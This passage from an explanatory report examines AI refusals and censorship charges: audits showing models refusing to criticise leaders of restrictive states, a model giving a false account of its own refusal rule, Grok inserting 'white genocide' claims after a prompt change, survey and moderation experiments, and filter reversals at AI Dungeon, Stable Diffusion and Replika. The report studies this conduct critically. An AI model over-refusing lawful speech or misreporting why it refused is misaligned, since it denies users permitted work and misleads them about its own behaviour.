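Greene and Shapiro recorded no refusals but found a similar problem. When they asked for a social media post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22% of the time. When they asked for "yes", GPT-4o argued "no" in 11% of posts and DeepSeek in 13%. Grok and Gemini switched sides in 2–6% of posts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek switched sides less often when giving a direct answer, 3–8% of the time.

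Greene and Shapiro used GPT-4o to judge which side each reply took, and it was right 89% of the time when they checked it against human coders. Some of the apparent switches are therefore GPT-4o's errors, though the low figures for Grok and Gemini suggest that most are not. "No" may have caused more trouble because Greene and Shapiro told the models to write questions that accepted the headline's premise, so a "no" often meant arguing for something few people believe. For example, when asked to argue that event organisers should not always put the audience's safety first, DeepSeek wrote a post in favour of safety.

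Omissions are even harder to measure. In the audit by Noels and colleagues, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures, but it often left out points that most other models mentioned, perhaps because its answers were short.

### Which leaders models will criticise

The clearest evidence of unequal treatment concerns foreign governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a March 2026 test of ten models from six companies. The Board, which Meta funds through an independent trust, compared five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

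In each country the researchers picked four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution such as the House of Lords, and the government as a whole. They asked every model for a protest flyer criticising each target and a satirical limerick about it. They also asked for yes-or-no opinions and for texts that justified or depicted violence. They repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 replies. They switched off the cloud providers' extra content filters, so the results mainly reflect refusals by the models themselves.

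The models refused 34% of the requests to criticise authorities in the restrictive countries and 14% in the freer ones. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal (the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of an answer) were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. The estimate is rough because it is based on only ten countries, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27.

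The New Humanitarian reports that refusal rates were highest for China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia. Although Taiwan is a democracy that protects free speech, it came fifth, ahead of Turkey.

The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refused for freer countries | Refused for restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
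| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but treated both groups alike. Google's two models behaved very differently, so the company that built a model doesn't fully explain the pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 often refused requests about almost every country, including 47.5% of those about Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States, and 82.5% of those about Taiwan.

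AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) opened with the flyers about named leaders, which show the difference most plainly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. When it declined to write one about Turkey's president, it said its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". The Trump flyers show that this was untrue, but a user who saw only the refusal could not have known. The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable in general.

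The study cannot show why the models behaved this way. The Board says the possible causes are biased training text, later training that makes models cautious, deliberate restrictions, or some combination of these. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the work, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that the models are "somehow reflecting the speech restrictions of repressive countries".

Concern for the user's safety could also explain some of the refusals. The flyer prompt said there was a protest in the country but did not say where the user was, or that the researchers were sending their requests from Australia. A model could reasonably have treated the user as someone in Riyadh who might go to prison for handing out the flyer. Consistent with this, the models generally refused flyers more often than limericks, and several refusals mentioned danger to people.

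Concern for the user can't explain every refusal. Gemini 3 Pro refused to produce anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws", the laws against insulting a monarch, as if Thai law applied to its own output. A flyer against Taiwan's president puts no one in Taipei at risk, so the high refusal rate for Taiwan suggests that the models had learned to avoid subjects connected with China, whatever the local law. A test that stated the user's location would help distinguish these explanations.

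Anthropic has released newer models since the test, so the rates for Claude may already be out of date. The two models that never refused to criticise a government, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, were also the most likely to produce violent material. Gemini 3 Flash justified violence against the authorities in 46% of cases, sometimes by appealing to a right of revolution.

### Slant in the answers

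On the Board's yes-or-no questions, the models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries, but the answers they did give were uneven. They were more likely to say that the freer governments deserved support, which many people would call good judgement, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones.

Safety concerns may again partly explain the second result. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% mentioned risk in the accompanying reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers for freer countries. The answers from DeepSeek's models are harder to justify on safety grounds. V3.2 took the government's side in all 60 of its answers about China, and R1 did so in 84%. R1 sided with Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time, so its answers about China don't reflect a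 general deference to governments.

American critics usually worry more about a left-leaning slant at home. The evidence for this slant comes mostly from studies of what models write, rather than what they refuse. In a 2025 working paper on perceived slant, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had users evaluate models' answers. According to Greene and Shapiro, the answers from xAI's Grok 3 came out as strongly left-leaning. xAI had presented Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. If Grok leaned left too, the lean probably comes at least partly from the text and methods that all these companies use, and not only from the politics of a company's staff.

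User ratings measure perceived bias, which matters for trust but isn't the same as actual bias. A correct answer may seem slanted to readers whose party disputes the facts. However, other methods point the same way. Noels and colleagues cite a study in which larger models, such as Llama 3 70B, tended towards progressive positions while smaller ones stayed closer to neutral. They also cite IssueBench, which introduced a set of 2.49 million realistic requests for help with writing about political issues and found that biases were common and persistent.

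Greene and Shapiro's reversed posts are only weak evidence of a left-wing slant. GPT-4o often wouldn't argue against funding public broadcasting, and opposition to that funding is more common on the right. But when they asked it to argue that Elon Musk should face serious consequences if he funded Democrats, it defended his right to support any party. Among the "no" posts, GPT-4o reversed those on free speech most often, and would not argue against free speech in four cases out of five. Many topics had only five questions, too few to establish a partisan pattern.

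Companies can also add a slant deliberately, or fail to stop an employee from doing so. In May 2025, after a change to its system prompt, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked. xAI said the change had violated its "core values". This involved no refusals, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed it.

### Crude filters, legal caution or politics?

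Companies can reply that many refusals only look political. A filter that reacts to violent or sexual words will block some news and history, and a model trained to avoid legal trouble will avoid accusations against real people. Dai and colleagues offer good evidence for this defence. They ran the Wikipedia pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate content filter, which flagged 2.4% of them. Of the flagged pages, 81.5% were flagged for violence.

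The flagged pages included descriptions of police dramas and an account of human rights abuses in Turkmenistan. The filter also flagged a biographical text about Joe Biden's family because the text described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. A user who saw only that the filter had blocked a page about a Democratic president might have suspected a political motive.

Legal caution can also block lawful speech, without any political motive. GPT-5 declined to repeat a page about the Weinstein effect, the wave of sexual misconduct allegations that followed those against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, because the claims "could be defamatory". Legal scholars call it collateral censorship when a company that carries speech suppresses lawful material to avoid liability.

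This defence works less well against the Oversight Board's results. The Board used the same wording for every flyer request, changing only the country and the target, and the separate cloud filters were off. A filter that reacts to words like "protest" would have blocked the flyers about Trump as well. The particular leader or country made the difference, even if only through an association the model had picked up from its training text.

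Dai and colleagues also found changes in refusals whose timing looks political. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during tense ceasefire negotiations over Gaza. GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, citing medical details, in early September, the same week Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills. OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion.

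Those percentages come from only about ten pages per topic, and models' responses vary between attempts. The researchers checked the abortion result by sending GPT-4.1 the same pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", a control page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had accepted that page in the regular monitoring. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion probably did increase, but they could only speculate about the cause. A single company-wide decision is less likely because GPT-5 did not share GPT-4.1's change on Israel.

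The charge of censorship is therefore strongest against the Chinese models, whose refusals match the state's known restrictions, which Chinese rules require companies to enforce. Western models have also refused lawful political speech, and some protected foreign rulers more than democratic ones, but no one has shown that a government or company intended this. These audits give the least support to the common American complaint that companies use refusals to silence conservatives, although there is stronger evidence that the models' answers lean left.

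The Oversight Board has asked AI companies to publish any government requests that affect their models' responses, and to tell users when a refusal results from a legal restriction or official pressure. Google and Meta already publish some information about government requests to remove online content.

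## What restrictions does the public want, and does a suspected political motive change that?

People in most countries support limits on what AI can produce, even on some material they would let a person produce without AI. Far fewer trust the companies and governments that would set those limits. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether suspecting a political motive turns people against an AI safety feature, but experiments on social media moderation suggest that people care a great deal about whether a restriction is fair.

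### Limits on what AI may produce

The broadest survey comes from The Future of Free Speech (2025), the think tank that ran the chatbot audits described earlier. The polling company YouGov and its partners questioned people in 33 countries for it in October 2024. Some questions concerned AI-generated content that offends minorities or religion, insults the national flag, or shows a politician in a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording).

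Fewer than half of respondents in every country supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the flag, according to FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article by the think tank's director, Jacob Mchangama. Political deepfakes had the least support, with no more than 38% approval in any country. The magazine Reason puts Americans' tolerance of sensitive AI-generated content, such as these deepfakes, at 21.5%. India and Pakistan were among the most permissive countries, according to NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds*.

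In every country except Taiwan, respondents most often said that governments and technology companies should both regulate AI content. For social media, more people favoured no regulation, or regulation by the companies alone. The support for restrictions is more credible because the think tank campaigns for free expression and had no incentive to find so much of it.

People seem to want stricter limits on AI-generated content than on human speech. Average support for free speech on the survey's general questions ranged from 54% to 88% across the 33 countries. Mchangama told the journalist Angele Latham that most Americans would allow people to insult the flag, but that far fewer would allow the same insult in AI-generated content. Fear of deception can't explain that difference, because insulting a flag doesn't deceive anyone.

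Another survey points to a possible explanation. In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how important four features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
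| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

People who valued free speech more also rated safety measures slightly higher, although supporters of free speech usually object more to moderation on social media. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that many people don't see a chatbot's output as equivalent to human speech, so limiting it doesn't seem to silence anyone.

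Support also depended on what a restriction was for. People in both countries cared much less about promoting social values than about preventing harm. Americans rated reducing bias almost as highly as safety, although American politicians who attack "woke" AI are often attacking bias reduction. The high scores should be discounted somewhat, because each description mentioned a benefit and no cost, and few people would call harmful content or unfair treatment unimportant. People might have answered very differently if asked whether AI should reduce bias by refusing lawful requests.

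### Wanting rules but not trusting the rule-makers

The largest recent US survey also found public support for rules, but very little trust in the people who might write them. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. It found that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.

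But only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. 20% trusted the federal government, 20% trusted international bodies, and 19% trusted state and local government. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%.

About half of all respondents must have wanted government involved without trusting the federal government, even if everyone who did trust it also wanted involvement. People who distrust AI companies have a good reason to want someone else to check them, even a government they don't much like. The remedies respondents chose fit this reading. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three answers, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Liability lets a court judge a company's conduct afterwards, so nobody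 has to trust the company's judgement in advance.

"Involved" is also vague. Of the eight specific areas the survey covered, privacy and child safety were the only two where majorities wanted more than a minimal government role. Neither answer shows much demand for rules about political speech. Anthropic sells AI and has proposed mandatory safety testing, so it benefits from evidence that the public wants regulation, though the 15% figure does not make the company look good.

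A Morning Consult poll for FIRE, a free-speech group, shows how much the wording matters. It surveyed 2,005 registered US voters in May 2025. According to FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), 60% thought that sharing AI-generated content did more harm to elections than government regulation of it. But when voters had to choose, 47% put free speech in politics first, even if some deceptive content slipped through, and 37% put stopping deceptive content first.

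The headline overstates voters' support for free speech by calling it strong, since that side led by ten points and neither side had a majority. Many more voters, 81%, were concerned that officials would use rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism of themselves. Mchangama's article says 69% were at least "moderately" concerned, so the 81% presumably includes people who were only slightly concerned.

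Older polls on false information show similar ambivalence. In 2023, according to the same article, 55% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they supported government restrictions on false information online even if these limited free expression. *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech* (Calvert, 2025) reports that support had slipped by early 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,123 Americans.

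People thus tend to support a restriction when a question describes the harm it would prevent, and to hesitate when the question mentions free speech or an official who might misuse the rule. Calling a safety feature censorship raises both concerns, so it could reduce support for the feature without changing anyone's opinion of the content it blocks.

### Disagreement about removing posts

Nobody has run that test on AI, so the best experiments available are on why Republicans and Democrats disagree about social media moderation. Better evidence might settle the matter if the parties disagreed only about which posts were false or hateful, but no neutral rule would satisfy people who judged each case by whose side it helped.

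Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, separated these explanations with an experiment on 1,120 US Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. Each person saw two false headlines, one favourable to their own party and one favourable to the other. One pro-Republican headline, for example, said that President Biden had broken his own mask mandate within hours of signing it. The researchers told everyone that independent fact-checkers had established that both headlines were false.

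| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Party advantage explained only a little of this gap. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that hurt their side and 64% of those that helped it. Republicans were equally reluctant to remove either kind.

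Disagreement about the facts also explained little of the gap between the parties. Respondents rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate despite the warning, and they were more likely to believe those that suited their party. But when Appel and colleagues looked only at people who agreed that a headline was false, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. Most of the gap came from a general difference in how willing Democrats and Republicans were to remove false material.

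Other research suggests this difference can change over time. Appel and colleagues cite a study from about 15 years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech. Party leaders have since changed their message, and voters may have followed them. The experiment also predates the Twitter Files, Meta's policy change and Donald Trump's second term, so the 2021 percentages may not describe opinion now that Republicans control the federal agencies that can pressure AI companies.

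When false posts have serious consequences, more people want action taken. For *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (2023), Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues asked 2,564 Americans in late 2021 to judge 16 invented cases each. They used a conjoint design, varying several details of each case at random so that they could estimate the effect of each detail separately. These details included the topic, the harm that followed, the number of followers, the account holder's party and whether the person had posted false information before.

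Majorities chose to remove the posts on all four topics, from 58% for climate change denial to 71% for Holocaust denial. Compared with no consequences, severe consequences such as deaths at a violent demonstration raised the chance of removal by 9 percentage points and the chance of account suspension by 19. A repeated offence raised the chance of removal by 4 points and of suspension by 17. The account holder's party made little difference, and people did not generally punish the other side's accounts more than those on their own side.

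Republicans were again less willing to intervene, even when Kozyreva and colleagues compared only people with accurate beliefs about the topic. But most Republicans chose to remove Holocaust denial, as did most people who said they valued free speech over stopping disinformation. So people can be committed to free speech in general and still support restricting content they see as bad enough.

### Suspecting the other side

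*Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) also measured what people believed about their political opponents. In December 2023, the researchers showed 3,357 Americans four descriptions of hateful posts, which varied in the group attacked, the severity of the language, and the poster's party and occupation. Participants decided whether to remove each post and whether to deactivate the account. They then guessed what a typical Republican and a typical Democrat would do.

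Overall, participants removed 60.4% of posts attacking Black people, 58.6% of those attacking Jews, 54.8% of those attacking Palestinians and 54.6% of those attacking white people. Both Democrats and Republicans prioritized removing posts against Black people and Jews over posts against white people, and both removed more posts as the language got worse. Only Democrats gave Palestinians more protection than white people. The parties disagreed mainly over how much to remove. Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act, including against posts from fellow Democrats.

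People were less accurate when guessing what the other party would remove. Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black people and overestimated how often they would remove posts attacking white people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts attacking white people or Jews. Each party therefore overestimated how much the other would use moderation to protect the groups it favoured.

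Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a suspected political motive, and the suspicion was largely wrong. Suspicion of AI companies could still be right, since ordinary voters don't set the companies' rules. But suspicion can arise without a lopsided rule, because two people may want to block much the same content and still each expect the other to abuse the power to block it.

In *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness*, King, Phillips and Carley (2025) asked 1,010 American social media users about ten measures against false information, such as labels, removals and bans. Each participant rated eight of the ten on five-point scales. The researchers randomly told some participants that platforms would carry out the measures and others that the government would require them.

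People who rated a measure one point fairer supported it 0.62 points more on average, after adjusting for their other ratings. Each extra point for effectiveness was associated with 0.30 points more support, and each extra point for intrusiveness with 0.07 points less. Many people opposed banning repeat offenders even though they thought it would work. Labels and notices to users were more popular than removals.

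The connection between fairness and support may be partly circular, because someone who dislikes a measure for any reason may call it unfair. The researchers didn't vary fairness themselves, but they did randomly assign whether platforms or the government carried out the measures, so that comparison is stronger evidence. People supported the measures more when platforms carried them out, and also rated them fairer and less intrusive. The difference was greater among Republicans and independents than among Democrats.

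Republicans also gave fairness slightly more weight. King and colleagues connect this with a 2022 Pew poll in which about 70% of Republicans thought big technology companies favoured liberal views, while 22% of Democrats thought the companies favoured conservative ones. People who expect the rules to work against them have a reason to oppose even a neutrally worded rule. The researchers note that platforms may remove Republican posts more often because Republicans share more low-quality news, so unequal removals don't prove a political motive. But people who already suspect one will probably see the removals as confirmation.

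### How users react to a refusal

Opinions about a policy may not predict how someone feels when a chatbot turns down their own request. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Let Them Down Easy!*, in which 480 Americans gave 3,840 ratings of replies to 20 mild questions, such as how vaccines work or what some classic jokes are. The researchers gave participants either a harmless or a harmful reason for asking. Someone asking about vaccines might be a medical student or a person writing a speech full of false claims about them.

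The reply was either a full answer or one of four alternatives: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered safer information, or a vague partial answer with no notice that anything had been left out. The table gives each alternative's average difference from a full answer on seven-point scales.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
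| Flat refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 | −2.36 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 | −1.45 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 | −1.71 |
| Vague partial answer | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 | −0.62 |

Full answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 for satisfaction, while flat refusals averaged only about 2. Explaining a refusal raised the transparency score by about 1.5 points compared with a flat refusal, but reduced frustration by only about half a point.

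The vague partial answer did best by a wide margin, and Zheng and colleagues recommend that companies use it more. But it worked partly by hiding the refusal. Participants rated it as slightly more transparent than an open refusal with a reason, presumably because many didn't notice that anything was missing. A company that followed this advice might have happier users only until they found out, as the protest over Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard suggests. A partial answer with a clear note about what was left out might avoid this problem, but the experiment didn't include one.

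Participants' satisfaction varied far more with whether a reply matched their expectations than with whether their reason for asking was harmless or harmful. But they rated the match after seeing the reply, and someone who has just received a useless answer is unlikely to say they expected it.

The setting also limits how far the results apply. Participants were role-playing, and refusing to explain vaccines seems harder to justify than refusing to explain nerve gas, so the experiment is best read as evidence about over-refusal. It involved no political dispute, and participants weren't told who had decided that the chatbot should refuse, so it can't show whether suspecting bias would have made people angrier.

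### Is the anger reactance?

Critics of safety features sometimes argue that restrictions backfire because people want what they can't have. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that people feel they have lost. Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. Forceful language makes people feel that their freedom is threatened, so they resist the message or even do the opposite.

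PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* describes a meta-analysis that tested this sequence using 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. In an experiment with 158 people, *Polite But Boring?* (2026) found that polite feedback from a chatbot produced less anger and less sense of a threat to freedom. The chatbot was giving feedback, not refusing a request, so the finding shows only that a machine's tone can provoke reactance.

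Reactance and the two obvious alternative explanations predict different patterns of objection. If people object because they disagree about the content, they should stop objecting once they agree that it is false or harmful. If they object because they distrust the decision-maker, their support for the same rule should depend on who applies it. If they object out of reactance, their objections should depend mainly on how strongly they feel that the rule limits their own choices, whoever makes it and whatever it covers.

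Disagreement about content is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Appel and colleagues, Republicans still opposed removal when they agreed that a headline was false. In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, the two parties largely agreed on which posts were worse but still differed over how many to remove. Content does matter to some extent, since Holocaust denial drew much more support for removal than climate change denial did.

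Distrust explains more of the opposition to moderation policies than reactance does. It fits the lower support for government measures, the importance of perceived fairness, and Republicans' stronger reactions to both. Reactance would predict a large effect of intrusiveness, but King and colleagues found a very small one, even though they asked people about measures that could affect their own posts. The effect was still small, at about −0.10 points, when the government imposed the measure.

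One result in the same survey does look like reactance. The least popular of the ten measures was a short delay before users could share a post they had barely looked at. The delay removes no content and takes no political side, so disagreement about content and fear of bias don't explain the dislike very well. It does get in the way of something the user is trying to do. But participants also thought it was ineffective, and impatience alone might explain their reaction.

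Reactance is more plausible when a chatbot refuses a user's own request. Flat refusals caused more frustration than refusals with a reason, although both withheld the answer, so the wording itself had an effect. But more of the frustration seems to come from not getting the information, since partial answers helped much more than explanations did. Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether participants felt their freedom was threatened, or whether a refusal made them want the information more, so reactance can't be distinguished from disappointment that the tool didn't work.

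Distrust and a general dislike of removing speech explain the survey and moderation results better than reactance does. Reactance may add to the annoyance at a curt or preachy refusal. A company could reduce reactance with a politer message, but that would do little for a user who thinks the company's rules favour the other party.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have described the same AI feature to some people as "safety" and to others as "censorship" and then compared their support for it. Existing studies come close. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch compared different purposes, but each purpose also involved different content. Solomon and colleagues left the word "censor" out of their questions to avoid a partisan reaction, but they didn't test a version that included it.

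Such a test would be useful because the figures from Appel and colleagues fit two explanations. In each party, the share who wanted to remove a false headline and the share who called removal censorship add up to nearly 100%, as they would if people mostly used "censorship" for removals they already opposed. In that case, hearing the word from a politician might change little. But the word could also cause some of the opposition, especially among people who have never thought about content filters.

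A good test would describe one feature, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen, in identical words to everyone. Researchers would randomly vary whether the feature was called "safety" or "censorship" and, independently, the reason given for it: a danger, a legal risk, pressure from a government of one party or the other, or the political views of the company's staff. They could repeat the test with a filter for slurs or election claims. People might support the pathogen filter whatever it was called, because members of both parties want protection from serious harm, while support for the election filter might fall sharply once a political motive was mentioned.

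Most of the evidence so far is what people say in surveys, and the figures for refusals come from invented requests. Participants who received a flat refusal rated their willingness to use the chatbot again almost three points lower than those who received a full answer. Nobody checked whether they would have left, reworded the question or tried another model.

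## Which refusals and filters have companies withdrawn after complaints?

Companies rarely withdraw a filter completely when users complain. More often they make it less sensitive, lift it for some users, or keep it and change what people see when it triggers. Complaints have worked best when the filter made obvious mistakes or paying customers asked for refunds, and calling the filter censorship seems to have made little difference.

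| Case | Feature attacked | Company's response | Time taken | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon, 2021 | A filter for sexual content about children, and staff reading private stories | Ended the reading and sent flagged requests to another model | About 16 weeks | A narrower filter |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, 2022 | Removal of sexual images from the training data | Loosened the filter | 13 days | Removal of the most explicit images |
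| Replika, 2023 | A block on erotic roleplay | Lifted it for existing users | About 7 weeks | The block for newer users |
| Gemini's images, 2024 | Misplaced diversity and needless refusals | Stopped drawing people, then relaunched | 3 weeks to the pause, 6 months more to the return | Limits on real people, children, gore and sex |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Moving sensitive chats to another model | Explained the switch and promised adults looser rules | No reversal | The switch |
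| Gemini's filters, 2026 | Blocked or erased fiction | Tidied up error messages | No announced reversal | The filters |

### Three early revolts

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. Its maker, the Utah startup Latitude, used a model from OpenAI. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI discovered that some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and told Latitude to act. Latitude's own account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, adds that the company had to choose between OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked fantasy violence, and building its own in a hurry.

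Latitude built its own filter and switched it on as a test on 26 April 2021 without telling players, Utah Business reported. The filter reacted to the phrase "8-year-old laptop". In VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said it had stopped the game from mentioning her character's children. Players also learned that staff could read private stories that the filter flagged, and might then look through the same person's other stories. A player who found a security flaw in the game analysed 188,000 adventures and found sexually explicit words in 31% of them.

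Some players called this censorship. One accepted the ban on sexual content about children but expected Latitude to extend it, and objected to "the creeping nature of such censorship". Utah Business presents censorship as the players' main complaint, but those VICE interviewed talked mostly about errors and privacy.

AI Dungeon's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. NovelAI, a rival that had not yet released a product, gained more than 6,000 members on its chat server within days. That is a large number compared with AI Dungeon's roughly 20,000 daily players, though people who joined the server did not necessarily stop playing AI Dungeon.

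Latitude changed its policies in August after complaints. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes the company's announcement that requests caught by OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own slower models instead of being blocked. Latitude also stopped reading private stories and said it agreed with players that the practice invaded their privacy.

Latitude had other reasons to retreat. It admits that the filter banned some players by mistake. It also found sexual material about children in its own training data and in OpenAI's model, so it had banned some people for scenes that the AI wrote. In May, someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to an outside firm that Latitude says it never hired. After the leak, letting more strangers read private stories would have been hard to defend.

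Latitude later changed its main AI supplier but kept a filter against content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* describes how the game now writes several possible replies and shows one that passes the filter, so players seldom notice it. Latitude no longer punishes anyone for what happens in a private story, and it dropped human review and most of the visible blocking after the backlash.

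Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's open-weight image generator, went through the same dispute more quickly. Version 2.0 came out on 24 November 2022, according to Creative Bloq. Stability AI had removed nude and sexual pictures from the training data, so the model had little ability to generate them. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the aim was to prevent images of child abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, as The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove an external filter, so the training data is a natural place to intervene.

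Fortune (2022) reported that this explanation did not prevent accusations of censorship. Users also suspected Stability AI of removing popular artists, because prompts for pictures in a named artist's style had stopped working. Mostaque said this was a side effect of replacing the part of the system that interprets prompts. The new part had been trained on data with fewer artists and celebrities.

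Stability AI filtered the training pictures for Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a detector that scored each one from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, and dropped anything above 0.1. This removed a great many harmless photographs of people, and the model became worse at drawing people. Stability AI said in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "listened to our users" and made the filter less aggressive. According to Microsoft Azure's listing for the model, the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.98, so version 2.1 excluded only pictures that the detector scored as almost certainly unsafe.

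Stability AI could therefore truthfully say that it still filtered adult content, although very little of the original filter was left. Poor quality explains the change at least as well as the charge of censorship does, because the company had a measurable fault to fix. Fixing it also pleased the people who were complaining about censorship.

### Replika's users and their lost partners

Replika, an app from the US company Luka, offers an AI companion that users can designate as a friend, partner or spouse. Early in February 2023, the companions stopped joining in erotic roleplay, which had been part of the paid subscription, and began to change the subject. Tong (2023) reports in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that the app had two million users, of whom 250,000 paid. At the annual price of $69.99, those subscribers would have brought in about $17.5 million a year.

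*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Harvard Business School, measured the reaction to the update. The researchers collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums about Replika and used software to classify the mood of each.

| Reddit posts about Replika | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
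| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.1%) | 321 (3.3%) |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

Much of the increase came from people posting more. The share of posts that were negative rose less, from about a quarter to 38%, but it did not rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023. The software's labels were rough. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had classed as sad, they found explicit sadness in 65, and in 40 the writer felt they had lost their Replika altogether.

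People who post on Reddit are probably more attached to the app than most users, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 320 users of various AI companions. Some imagined an update that made their companion cold towards them. They rated how much they would mourn at 51 out of 100 on average, compared with 8 for people who imagined no change. The average was 39 if the company let them go back to the old version.

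On 24 March, about seven weeks after removing erotic roleplay from Replika, Luka let some users restore it. Tong reports in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* that only people who had joined before 1 February could switch back. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, wrote that the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". She offered newer customers, who had not lost such a partner, a separate romance app in future.

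Luka lifted the block only for the customers who felt robbed, some of whom were demanding refunds, and kept it for everyone else. This suggests that Luka was compensating those customers and had not come to see the block as censorship, which would have been a reason to lift it for everyone. Its former head of AI told Tong that Replika had put more emphasis on sexual content once it saw that this increased subscriptions, though Kuyda disputed that the company had lured anyone with promises of sex.

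Why Luka removed the feature is less clear. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to Italy's data protection authority, which had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data after reports that children could reach sexual content. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the order to 2 February, which is consistent with that account. Kuyda denied any connection and said she wanted to set safety standards. But Luka changed the app worldwide, not just in Italy, and reversed the change for users who had joined before it while the Italian case was still open. If the regulator did prompt the removal, its influence outside Italy was brief once customers protested. The authority later fined Luka €5 million after concluding that the suspected infringements had occurred.

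### Google stops drawing people

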